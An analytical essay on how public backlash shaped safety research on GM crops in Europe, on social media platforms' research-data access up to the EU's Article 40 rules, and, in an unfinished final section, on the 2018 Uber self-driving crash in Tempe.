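Funding grew, but by less than it appears. Neither sum is adjusted for inflation. The midpoints of the two periods are 13 years apart, and if prices rose by 2.5 percent a year, the yearly average grew by a factor of 3.1 rather than 4.3. The later sum also includes product development. Nine of its 50 projects are in a chapter on biomaterials and biofuels, with titles about poplars for energy, alternative sources of rubber and vaccines made in plants. If those nine projects cost the average amount, they took €36 million, and excluding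 them lowers the growth factor further, to about 2.5. The earlier sum also includes a few projects that were mainly about something else.

The two lists also overlap. Biofortified's *15 years, 81 projects, 400 teams and €70 million* (2010) lists the twelve food projects from the earlier review, five of which reappear among the ten food-safety projects in the later one. The Commission's total of "more than 130" projects therefore counts at least five projects twice.

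It's harder to say how much of the growth came from the backlash. The EU's whole research budget roughly doubled between the two periods, so GMO safety would have received more money even if its share had stayed the same. But the later volume's editors state that many projects set out to address public concerns, which they call more important than the scientific unknowns. At least six of the 50 projects dealt with communication or public attitudes, including one on whether European consumers buy GM food. Joyce Tait, who directed a research centre on innovation at Edinburgh University, told *Nature Biotechnology* in 2003 that the EU programme contained very little to encourage research on the science itself, because the Commission was reluctant to put such proposals to the European Parliament. If Tait was right, the backlash shifted public research away from developing GM crops and towards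 testing their safety.

### What a field trial supplies

A field trial is a small outdoor test of whether the inserted gene remains stable from one generation to the next and how the plant compares with other varieties. Researchers also use it to look for risks to people, animals and the environment. According to Lheureux and Menrad, the results are a core part of what a company submits to the regulator for the safety assessment. Laboratory studies also depend on crops grown in quantity. A chemist comparing the nutrients in GM and ordinary maize needs harvests of both, as does a toxicologist feeding them to rats.

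The 76 percent fall in notifications does not mean that safety data fell by the same amount. Large companies submitted 65 percent of the notifications between 1991 and 2001, while public research institutes and universities submitted only 16 percent. Seed companies run field trials largely to find out which varieties are worth selling. If a company can no longer sell them, it stops the trials, and the safety data it would have collected concerns products that nobody will grow. The loss is more serious for general questions, such as how far pollen travels or how a new way of farming affects insects.

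A field-trial notification can cover several sites over several years, so the Commission's later count also includes site-years. Spain and France had about 65 percent of the roughly 7,600 site-years notified between late 2002 and 2007. Britain's notifications fell from 209 in 1991–2001 to six in the later period, and Italy's fell from 272 to six. A researcher studying how a GM crop affects British hedgerows could learn little from maize trials in Spain.

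Companies accounted for most of the recovery after 2002. The share of notifications from research establishments fell from around half to 15 percent by 2007, when large companies submitted almost 80 percent. That 15 percent was about 17 of the year's 111 notifications, compared with a public-sector average of around 26 a year under the old directive. The European Commission suggests that reasons for the decline include the cost of preparing notifications and monitoring trials, vandalism, and the possibility that GM technology was no longer at the cutting edge of science.

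The United States, which had no moratorium, is a useful comparison. Its field trial notifications kept rising while Europe's fell, peaking at 1,141 in 2002, and there were still 867 in 2007. American rules require a new notification every year, so only the trends can be compared with Europe's. Europe's sharp decline began within about a year of the last approval, and the United States had no similar drop. The backlash is therefore a much more likely cause of the decline than a general loss of interest in the technology.

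### Why projects were cancelled

Between February and April 2002, the Commission surveyed companies, universities and public research centres through questionnaires and interviews, and it published the results in March 2003. According to the press release, which Times Higher Education printed as *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology* (2003), 39 percent of all respondents and 61 percent of those in the private sector had cancelled GMO research projects in the previous four years.

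Respondents most often blamed the unclear legal situation, though only about 22 percent gave it as their main reason, according to *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research news service. Low public acceptance and an uncertain market came next. Universities and public institutes, up to a quarter of which had dropped projects, more often mentioned a lack of funding and doubts about whether the science would work.

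These answers fit the pattern of the field trials, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Companies often cancel research projects, and the published results don't give a normal cancellation rate for comparison. Respondents whose projects were going badly may also have preferred to blame the law. The survey covered GMO research in general, so it can't show how many of the cancelled projects would have produced safety data.

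### Britain's Farm Scale Evaluations

The backlash led Britain to run the world's largest field experiment on GM crops during the moratorium. In 1998 English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, warned about herbicide-tolerant crops. Farmers could spray these crops later in the season with chemicals that kill almost every other plant, including the weeds that feed insects and birds. The government also had a political motive, because a large study gave ministers a reason to wait. An account republished by the campaign site GMWatch (2002) describes a government under pressure from industry to allow planting, since the EU had already approved some of the crops, while public opinion was turning against them.

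Three research institutes began work in April 1999. In *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops*, Squire recalls that nobody had studied the ecological effects of genetically modified herbicide-tolerant (GMHT) crops at a large scale, even in countries that already grew them. Fields vary enormously with soil, weather and the farmer's habits. The team's statisticians calculated that they would need 60 to 75 fields of each crop to detect an effect despite this variation.

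Farmers split each field in half. They grew an ordinary variety on one half, managed as usual, and the GM variety on the other, sprayed with the matching herbicide. Researchers counted weeds and their seeds, and collected insects from the plants and soil with a suction sampler. *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* published the results for the spring-sown crops in October 2003, and those for winter oilseed rape followed in March 2005.

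The table combines four accounts of the experiment. The numbers of fields come from *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which reused the data. *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (Heard, Hawes and colleagues, 2003) gives the weed measurements for the spring-sown crops, and Farmers Weekly's *Final GM crop trial shows wildlife gap* reports those for winter rape. *Weed seed resources for birds in fields* (Gibbons, Bohan and colleagues, 2006) works out how the changes affected the food of 17 seed-eating bird species.

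| Crop | Fields | Weeds in the GM half compared with the conventional half | Bird species with less food / more food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beet | 66 | Weight and seeds between one-third and one-sixth | 16 / 0 |
| Spring oilseed rape | 67 | Weight and seeds between one-third and one-sixth | 16 / 0 |
| Winter oilseed rape | 65 | Broad-leaved weeds one-third; grass weeds three times as many | 10 / 1 |
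| Maize | 68 | Weight 82% higher, seeds 87% higher | 0 / 7 |

These differences came from how farmers used herbicides, not from the inserted gene itself. In ordinary beet and spring rape, farmers spray around sowing time, and weeds that come up later survive to set seed. Farmers with the GM varieties sprayed later and killed those weeds as well. Maize gave the reverse result because conventional growers used very powerful herbicides, mainly atrazine. Afterwards, the soil in the GM halves of the beet and spring rape fields still held about 20 percent fewer weed seeds, so repeated planting might have reduced the number further. Gibbons and colleagues did not measure the birds themselves, and their conclusions assume that farmers would replace most conventional crops with GM ones and manage them as in the trials.

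In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, told Parliament that Britain would oppose the commercial growing of the GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the EU if farmers managed them as in the trials. She agreed in principle to the GM maize, provided farmers grew it as in the trials or in some other way that did no harm. The companies would also have to study how herbicide use on conventional maize was changing. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, she added that both the best and the worst crops for the environment in the trials were conventional, although the government had far less control over conventional crops.

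The weak point of the trials was that they compared GM maize with maize grown using atrazine, which the EU was phasing out. BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004) describes how a committee of MPs called the comparison invalid and wanted new trials before any planting. The committee was right that the comparison was going out of date, though trials begun in 1999 could have avoided this only by guessing what regulators would do. Beckett responded with a further analysis, published in *Nature* on the same morning as the MPs' report, and maintained that the result still held.

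The argument soon stopped mattering in practice, because Bayer CropScience, which owned the maize, abandoned it in Britain on 31 March 2004. The company argued that the government's conditions made the crop uneconomic, according to CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*. Ministers had used the evidence to judge each crop separately, much as the trials' designers intended, and no GM crop was grown commercially in Britain. The trials had still produced knowledge about weeds, insects and herbicides that applied to ordinary farming, but ministers had little power to act on it there.

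### The cost of destroyed trials

Activists attacked many of the British fields. Squire said this lost the experiment "very little" data, because it had enough fields to lose a few. By the end, many of the researchers regarded the damage as something like bad weather. The farmers who lent their land fared much worse, and some were physically attacked. The law gave them limited help. In October 2001 the High Court ruled that the authorities could not use public order laws against people who destroyed GM crops if nobody else was in the field to feel threatened, according to CORDIS's *Commission presents GMO research projects*.

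Few experiments had more than 60 fields per crop. In August 2010, activists ended an experiment at Colmar in France by uprooting all 70 of its vines, which the public institute INRA was using to test resistance to a virus that damages vineyards. Vines take years to mature, so a replacement experiment would have taken much longer than one season.

Trials that survived were expensive to protect. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues calculated the costs of Swiss field trials of GM wheat that began in 2008. For every euro spent on research, the public paid another 78 cents for security, 31 cents for biosafety measures and 17 cents for official supervision. A budget of €1 million would have included about €440,000 for research. This is another reason to distrust spending totals as a measure of safety research after a backlash, since part of the money may pay for fences and guards.

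### Pusztai and the snowdrop potatoes

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on British television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown poorly and had weakened immune systems. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a lectin, a protein that protects plants against insects. Pusztai had not yet published the work, which the Scottish government department for agriculture had funded. The institute suspended him and did not renew his contract. In June 1999 the Royal Society judged the experiments badly designed and their results inconclusive. *The Lancet* nevertheless published part of the work that October, a ten-day experiment with six rats per group.

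Pusztai argued that something about the genetic modification itself, rather than the snowdrop lectin, had harmed the rats. If so, any GM food might be harmful in the same way. The experiment could not settle this, partly because the GM and ordinary potatoes also differed in other ways.

In February 2000, a few months after the *Lancet* paper, the EU project SAFOTEST began to develop a better test. Its researchers made three kinds of GM rice. One contained the same snowdrop lectin, another a kidney bean lectin that is highly toxic to mammals, and the third an insecticide from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Rats ate the rice for 90 days, and in the bean lectin study one group also received an extra dose of purified lectin. If the extra lectin strengthens an effect seen with the GM rice alone, the lectin is probably responsible. If it doesn't, that suggests a side effect of the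 modification.

The rats that ate the bean-lectin rice received about 30 milligrams of lectin per kilogram of body weight a day. The researchers could detect its effects, so the method worked on a known poison. A second project, GMOCARE, started in the same month and looked for unintended changes in GM plants by measuring many substances at once rather than a short list of known nutrients and toxins.

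The Pusztai affair probably influenced both projects, though no document proves it. SAFOTEST used the disputed protein and a design that could separate the two competing explanations. Harry Kuiper, Hubert Noteborn and Ad Peijnenburg, who criticised Pusztai's methods in the same issue of *The Lancet*, all worked on one project or the other. But the European Commission's summary of SAFOTEST gives an earlier reason for the project. The Commission's food scientists had recommended animal studies in 1997 without specifying how to do them. As with the human-error studies after Three Mile Island, experts had identified the gap before the backlash.

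### Séralini and three answers

In September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a biologist at the University of Caen, and colleagues published a two-year study of 200 rats in *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. They reported more tumours and earlier deaths among rats that ate NK603, a maize that tolerates the herbicide Roundup, or drank water containing Roundup. Photographs of rats with large tumours appeared around the world. The European Food Safety Authority rejected the conclusions within weeks. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, calling the results inconclusive, and another journal republished it in 2014.

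Séralini's team used groups that were too small to reliably distinguish an effect of the treatment from chance. For each sex, there were nine treated groups and one control group, each with ten rats of a strain that often develops tumours in old age without any treatment. Suppose half of all untreated rats get a tumour within two years. In a group of ten, the chance that seven or more get one is about 17 percent. With nine treated groups, the chance that this happens in at least one of them is about 82 percent, even if the treatment does nothing. In a group of 50, the chance that at least 70 percent get a tumour is only about one in 300.

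Three publicly funded projects then tested GM maize on rats, although GRACE had started in June 2012, before Séralini's paper appeared. The EU gave GRACE about €6 million to run feeding trials and review existing evidence. Its researchers fed rats MON810, a maize that makes its own Bt insecticide, in trials lasting 90 days and one year. G-TwYST (2014–2018) received about €3 million from the EU and was the most direct response to Séralini's paper. It tested NK603 for up to two years, with 50 rats of each sex per group in the cancer study. The French government spent about €2.5 million on GMO90+, which tested both kinds of maize on rats for six months and looked for early signs of harm in gene activity and body chemistry. None of the three projects found adverse effects from the maize.

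Together they cost about €11.5 million, as much as three average EU projects of the previous decade. The money was well spent if the aim was to answer a frightening claim about a food on the market, but responding to such claims is a poor way to choose research questions. The GRACE and G-TwYST teams concluded that feeding whole GM food to rats adds little unless earlier tests have given a specific reason for concern. The SAFOTEST researchers had been more enthusiastic about 90-day studies, but they had known which poison they were looking for. In 2013, the Commission had made a 90-day rat study compulsory for new applications. The main answer to Séralini came in 2018, more than five years after the photographs.

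### Were independent researchers free to look?

Critics of GM crops argue that most safety studies still come from the companies that sell them, and that there was too little public research to check the results. The Commission's list of projects partly supports this argument. Only ten of the 50 projects from 2001 to 2010 were about food safety, and at least three of those developed ways to detect GM material in food, which helps with labelling but doesn't show whether the food is harmful.

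The critics also point to seed licences, which often forbade research on patented GM seeds without the company's permission. In February 2009, 26 American insect scientists complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency that these terms prevented independent research on important questions. Their complaint was hard to dismiss because many of them worked with the industry and had nothing against the technology. Later that year the American seed industry agreed on principles that allow public researchers to study seeds already on sale, and several companies signed broad agreements with universities. Defenders of the system add that G-TwYST and GMO90+ were able to test Monsanto's maize, and that the Commission's reviewers, after 25 years of funded research, found GMOs no riskier in themselves than conventional plant breeding.

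The reply is fairly convincing for crops on the market, but it depends on the companies' consent and does little for crops that are not yet on sale. The EU project QPCRGMOFOOD, which developed detection methods, shows why access matters. Its researchers needed to know exactly where the inserted DNA sat in each plant's genome. They tried and failed to obtain material from additional GM lines, so they worked with eleven. In about half of the lines they studied, their DNA sequences conflicted with those the companies had given to regulators. These conflicts are not evidence of harm, but they show that risk assessors had been relying on data that needed correcting. The assessors learned this only about the crops that a public laboratory could obtain.

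## Social media: how scandals closed off the data

Public laboratories could check a seed company's claims by testing whatever crops they managed to obtain. Social media researchers depend far more on the companies they study, because only the companies have records of what each user saw, clicked on or scrolled past. A company accused in a scandal therefore holds most of the evidence about whether its critics are right. Outsiders can collect public posts, but they can't tell which ones an algorithm showed to a fourteen-year-old, or what that child would have done if shown different posts.

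After a scandal, a social media company has a good reason to restrict access to its data, since another leak would hurt its users and bring fines. It also has an excuse to keep out people who might find something embarrassing. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, and the company will cite privacy in either case. One rough check is whether the restriction fits the risk. Privacy is enough to explain blocking access to private messages, but it is a weak explanation for blocking posts that anyone can read or data that the company still sells.

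### The emotional contagion experiment

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, June 2014) reported an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. Kramer worked for Facebook, and the other two were academics. For a week in January 2012, Facebook left some friends' posts out of these users' news feeds. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, another saw fewer containing negative words, and control groups lost posts at random. Software counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

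People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and 0.4 more negative ones. Those who saw fewer negative posts used 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand and 0.6 more positive ones. The largest effects were 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). If the distributions were bell-shaped, a random person from the control group would score higher than a random person from the treated group about 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the treatment did nothing. The word counts were also a crude measure of mood, since "not happy" contains a positive word.

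Facebook's experiment shows why researchers want access to a platform. An effect too small to matter to one person may still matter across a billion, but detecting it takes a large sample. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers need about 39,000 people in each group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02²). Facebook had about 155,000 in each, and few universities could recruit a tenth as many.

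The outcry was about consent. The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, though nobody had told them about the experiment or let them opt out. Cornell University's ethics board had not reviewed the experiment, on the grounds that Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. The journal did not retract the paper, but it acknowledged the questions about consent and opting out when it published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

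Facebook responded to the outcry in October 2014 with staff training and an internal panel to review sensitive studies. It kept publishing research, including a 2015 study in *Science* by its employees of how 10 million American users encountered political news they disagreed with. It is therefore hard to show that the outcry reduced the company's published research, but easier to show how it changed the incentives. Facebook constantly changed its feed and tested the changes on users, which rarely made the news, but it got into trouble over a test whose results it had published. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, and colleagues later found a similar reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 participants, in which many people who would accept either of two policies for everyone objected to an experiment comparing them. Such reactions give companies a reason to keep running tests without publishing the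 results.

### What closed after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook data from Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. About 270,000 people had installed Kogan's personality quiz. Facebook's application programming interface (API), through which other programs request data, had also let the quiz collect information about their friends. Facebook estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

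By then Facebook had closed this route. It announced in April 2014 that apps would lose access to friends' data, and existing apps lost it a year later. The restrictions of 4 April 2018 applied to other interfaces, including those for pages, groups, events and Instagram. From that day, apps needed Facebook's approval to read the posts and comments on public pages, which any app could do before.

This affected academics who had nothing to do with Kogan. Many of them used Netvizz, a free tool by Bernhard Rieder of the University of Amsterdam, to download posts and comments from pages and groups. Without such tools, researchers had to copy material by hand or break Facebook's terms of service to compare the comments under two parties' pages or follow a rumour from group to group.

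The risk probably justified the restrictions on groups and events, which contain a good deal of personal information. Public pages are a harder case. Anyone can read them, but people who comment on a politician's page have not agreed to let a stranger store their names in a database. Facebook also had some grounds for distrusting academics, since one of them, Kogan, had just passed data to a political consultancy, although none of the new limits would have stopped him.

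Nobody has a good count of the Facebook studies that this prevented. Many researchers moved to CrowdTangle, a tool Facebook had bought in 2016 that tracked posts by public pages and groups. A simple count of papers about Facebook would therefore miss much of the loss, which was in research on comments and ordinary users.

Privacy was more clearly an excuse in a 2021 dispute. In 2019, Facebook had agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. In August 2021, it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the extension collected other people's data without consent, and cited its obligations under the order. Two days later, an FTC official wrote to the company that the order did not bar it from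 making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

### Access by agreement

Weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford proposed a compromise called Social Science One. A few senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements and learn what data Facebook held. Other researchers would apply to use some of it, receive funding from foundations, and publish without needing Facebook's approval.

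King and Persily expected the main dataset in about two months. It took 20, and by late 2019 the foundations were threatening to withdraw. In February 2020 Facebook released the data, which covered 38 million web links that users had shared. It had added random noise to the counts so that nobody could work out whether a particular person had been counted. If the noise is typically around 1,000 views, it hardly affects the count for a link with a million views, but it obscures the count for one with 500. The noise therefore does the most harm to research on rare material, such as a rumour in a small community.

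Apart from the noise, the American data was missing about half of Facebook's American users, those whose political leanings the company could not detect. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the fault in 2021, when he compared the dataset with a report that Facebook had just published on its most viewed content and the figures didn't match. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error, which may well have been the cause. But researchers had been using the data for a year and a half, and Giglietto could find the fault only because Facebook had released a second set of figures.

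The experiments around the 2020 US election went much better. Facebook's researchers worked with 17 outside academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker. None of the academics took money from the company, and they had the final say over what the papers concluded. The teams registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, and users consented to take part, unlike in 2012. However, only Facebook's employees could handle the raw data.

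In one experiment, more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram spent three months seeing the newest posts first instead of an algorithm's selection. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Another experiment, with more than 20,000 people, cut the posts they saw from like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on polarisation. Outside researchers could not have run these experiments without the platforms' cooperation, and the results remain some of the best evidence on how social media feeds affect political attitudes.

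Critics questioned how far the findings apply. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi, Przemyslaw Grabowicz and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, which they estimated cut the share of misinformation in users' feeds by about a quarter. The control group may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual, which would make the ordinary algorithm look better than it was. The experimenters replied that they had described the period as unusual and had not claimed that the results would hold at other times. This is a fair defence of the papers, but a weaker defence of citing them as a verdict on Facebook's algorithm in general.

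Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, thought the research rigorous but did not recommend the arrangement as a model. The academics could ask only for data they knew about, and they relied on Facebook's staff to explain what was possible. Wagner called this "independence by permission". Facebook could also decline to repeat the exercise at the next election.

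### What the studies of teenagers showed

Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents, and *The Wall Street Journal* began reporting on them in September 2021. Slides about Instagram and teenagers were the most damaging. According to one, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. According to another, among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13 percent in Britain and 6 percent in the United States traced them to Instagram.

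These percentages refer to girls and teenagers who already had the problem, which much of the commentary overlooked. Suppose 400 of 1,000 girls feel bad about their bodies. If Instagram makes it worse for 32 percent of them, that is 128 girls, or about 13 percent of the whole group. Facebook made this point in its reply and added that about 1 percent of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. It also said that for 11 of 12 problems, girls who struggled with the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt; body image was the exception. Some of the other findings came from only 40 teenagers.

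Surveys like these can't show that Instagram caused the harm, because teenagers may be wrong about why they feel bad. They don't support the company's reassurance either, because it relies on the same kind of answer. They were a good reason to run a proper experiment, and 1 percent of Instagram's teenage users is a very large number of people.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, had tried such an experiment. Court filings from American school districts' lawsuits against several social media companies, made public in November 2025, describe a 2020 study called Project Mercury. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, the company found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. It then ended the project. According to the filings, staff blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company,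 although some of its researchers privately defended the finding. Meta says the method was flawed because people who already believed Facebook was bad for them expected to feel better without it.

The objection is partly right. People know when they have given up Facebook, so their expectations affect the results of any study of this kind. But that is a reason to design a better study, perhaps one that changes the feed without telling people how, as Facebook did in the 2012 experiment. The result was also consistent with outside research. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018, their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. A university can run a study like that without the company's help, but it can't find out which posts had made people unhappy.

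Project Mercury ended before Haugen's disclosures, so they can't have caused it to end. But two former Meta researchers who had studied virtual reality, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that after the 2021 disclosures, the company's lawyers screened, altered and sometimes blocked research on harm to children. Sattizahn also said a manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Meta called the allegations a few examples stitched together into a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022, and that privacy law required it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

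The figure of 180 shows that the research did not stop, but it doesn't show which questions the lawyers ruled out. Better evidence on that comes from October 2025, when a District of Columbia court ordered Meta to hand over communications in which lawyers had advised employees to limit or remove research findings about teenagers. The court held that lawyer-client confidentiality did not apply because of an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. This was a preliminary ruling about documents, not a judgment that Meta had committed fraud, but it makes the whistleblowers' general account considerably more credible.

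In March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about children's safety, and a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their products since childhood. Both companies disputed the findings. Internal research was part of the evidence, which gives company lawyers a reason to oppose new studies, since any that find harm may later help a plaintiff. A jury could also punish a company for failing to investigate, but that risk is harder for a lawyer to tie to a particular survey.

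Meta later agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement over harm to young users, subject to court approval. It includes default time limits and restrictions on late-night use for American teenagers. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a report on data access for a British taskforce. Gardener (2026) writes in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that the report concluded researchers "still face significant barriers" to the data they need.

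### Twitter, CrowdTangle and pressure on researchers

Twitter had been the main exception to the trend. From January 2021, its academic programme let approved researchers download 10 million posts a month for free. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and in early 2023 it announced that it would end free access. The new prices started at $100 a month for 10,000 posts, and large users paid $42,000 a month or more.

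Ryan Murtfeldt and colleagues counted 27,453 studies since 2006 that used Twitter data. The number published each year grew until 2023, when it fell 13 percent. Papers often take more than a year to appear, so many of those published in 2023 must have used data collected before Twitter restricted access, and the eventual loss was probably larger. But the pandemic had also produced a burst of Twitter studies that would have faded anyway. A 2023 survey of 167 researchers by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research found 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, though researchers with a cancelled project had more reason to respond.

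Commercial pressures explain Twitter's decision to close access to its data better than a scandal does. Musk blamed bots and scammers, but the company badly needed revenue, and AI developers had made large collections of text more valuable. Reddit began charging for its data in the same year. Twitter continued to sell the posts, so privacy can't have been the main concern. It seems that a company that owns the data can close access for ordinary commercial reasons, and that a scandal mostly makes this easier to defend.

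Privacy was never much of a reason to close CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that tracked public posts. In 2020 a *New York Times* reporter began using it to post daily lists of the links with the most engagement on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Executives complained that engagement, which counts likes, comments and shares, gave a misleading picture of what most people saw. They broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, and Meta closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before the American presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, includes view counts and comments, which CrowdTangle never had, so it is better for some questions. But most newsrooms can't use it, and approved researchers must do most of their analysis inside Meta's secure environment.

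By then American misinformation researchers also faced political pressure. From 2023 a House committee under the Republican Jim Jordan demanded documents from Stanford, the University of Washington and others, alleging that they had helped the government censor conservatives. The researchers said they had studied false claims and reported some of them, but that the platforms decided what to remove. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a related lawsuit because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused their injuries. Stanford's Internet Observatory nevertheless lost most of its leading staff that year and stopped its election work, though the university denied closing it. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for misinformation research.

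This backlash was against the researchers rather than the technology. It left the field short of money and people just as the platforms were withdrawing the data, and the field might have coped more easily with either problem alone.

### Article 40

The European Union has tried to stop companies from deciding who gets access to their data. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) puts special duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 requires them to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks", which include illegal content and threats to elections, public health or children. In August 2026, the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the services subject to these duties, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026).

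The table compares the two routes, based on the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) and a policy paper by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profit groups | The same, but only with an affiliation to a research organisation |
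| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the EU country where the platform is based |
| Typical data | Posts and comments that anyone can see | Recommendation histories, internal documents |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, which the regulator can extend |

The platforms control the public route, and little has changed much as a result. The Weizenbaum Institute reported that researchers met inconsistent forms, stalling and poor data in the first year. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found Meta and TikTok in breach of their transparency obligations. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) describes burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin-based group, complained that TikTok confined civil society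 organisations to a restricted "clean room" while giving academics better access.

The DSA carries penalties, unlike agreements such as Social Science One. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*, the decision treats high fees for public data as unlawful, at least where researchers have no alternative, and bars platforms from rejecting people merely because they have no institutional affiliation. The Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta's case has moved more slowly for researchers, as Meta's commitments of November 2026 deal with how users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions.

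The route to non-public data, the more ambitious one, opened in October 2025. A researcher applies through an online portal to the regulator in either their own country or the platform's home country, but the regulator in the platform's home country always makes the decision. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researcher will access them, for example by transfer or inside a secure computer system. The platform can ask for changes and propose mediation, but the outcome does not bind the regulator. Commercial secrecy is a ground for stricter security, but not automatically for refusal. The law thus treats the companies' privacy argument as a reason for safeguards and lets a regulator judge whether they are using it as an excuse.

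Most of the work falls on Ireland, where many of the companies have their European headquarters. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) shows that the Irish regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then on the list.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe an early application they made with a colleague. They requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including posts that users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, finding that the application failed five of seven criteria. The team, who worked full-time at Dutch universities, had not proved that they were eligible researchers because their documents were not in an official language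 of the Irish authority. They had also expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the procedure came under Irish law.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and advise others to treat an application as a legal procedure, involving their university's lawyers and security officers from the start. The advice is sensible but favours large universities, and even a well-prepared team faces bigger obstacles. Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, drawing on a lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller, that a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

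By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official quoted in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) confirmed that no researcher had yet obtained access, but thought the process was improving as guidance appeared. In mid-September, more than ten months after the portal opened, Weller reported that there were still no approvals.

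The platforms are not to blame for all of this delay. They lobbied against the rules, arguing that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data, though Bruns notes that they sell some of it to customers. But a platform has nothing to refuse until a regulator approves an application, so nobody knows how hard the companies will resist. So far they have published thin catalogues of their data, which leaves applicants to guess what exists. Researchers particularly want the results of the companies' own tests of new features, like the experiment Facebook published in 2014.

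## Autonomous vehicles: what two crashes changed in safety methods

A car company also controls most of the data about its product, but it can't hide a serious crash, because police, witnesses and often federal investigators are involved. Two crashes in the United States turned opinion against Uber and Cruise, the companies that built the cars. Their rivals kept operating their own cars, so these cases show how a backlash affects safety research when it doesn't stop the rest of the industry.

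### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if the software made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

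| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, at times unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
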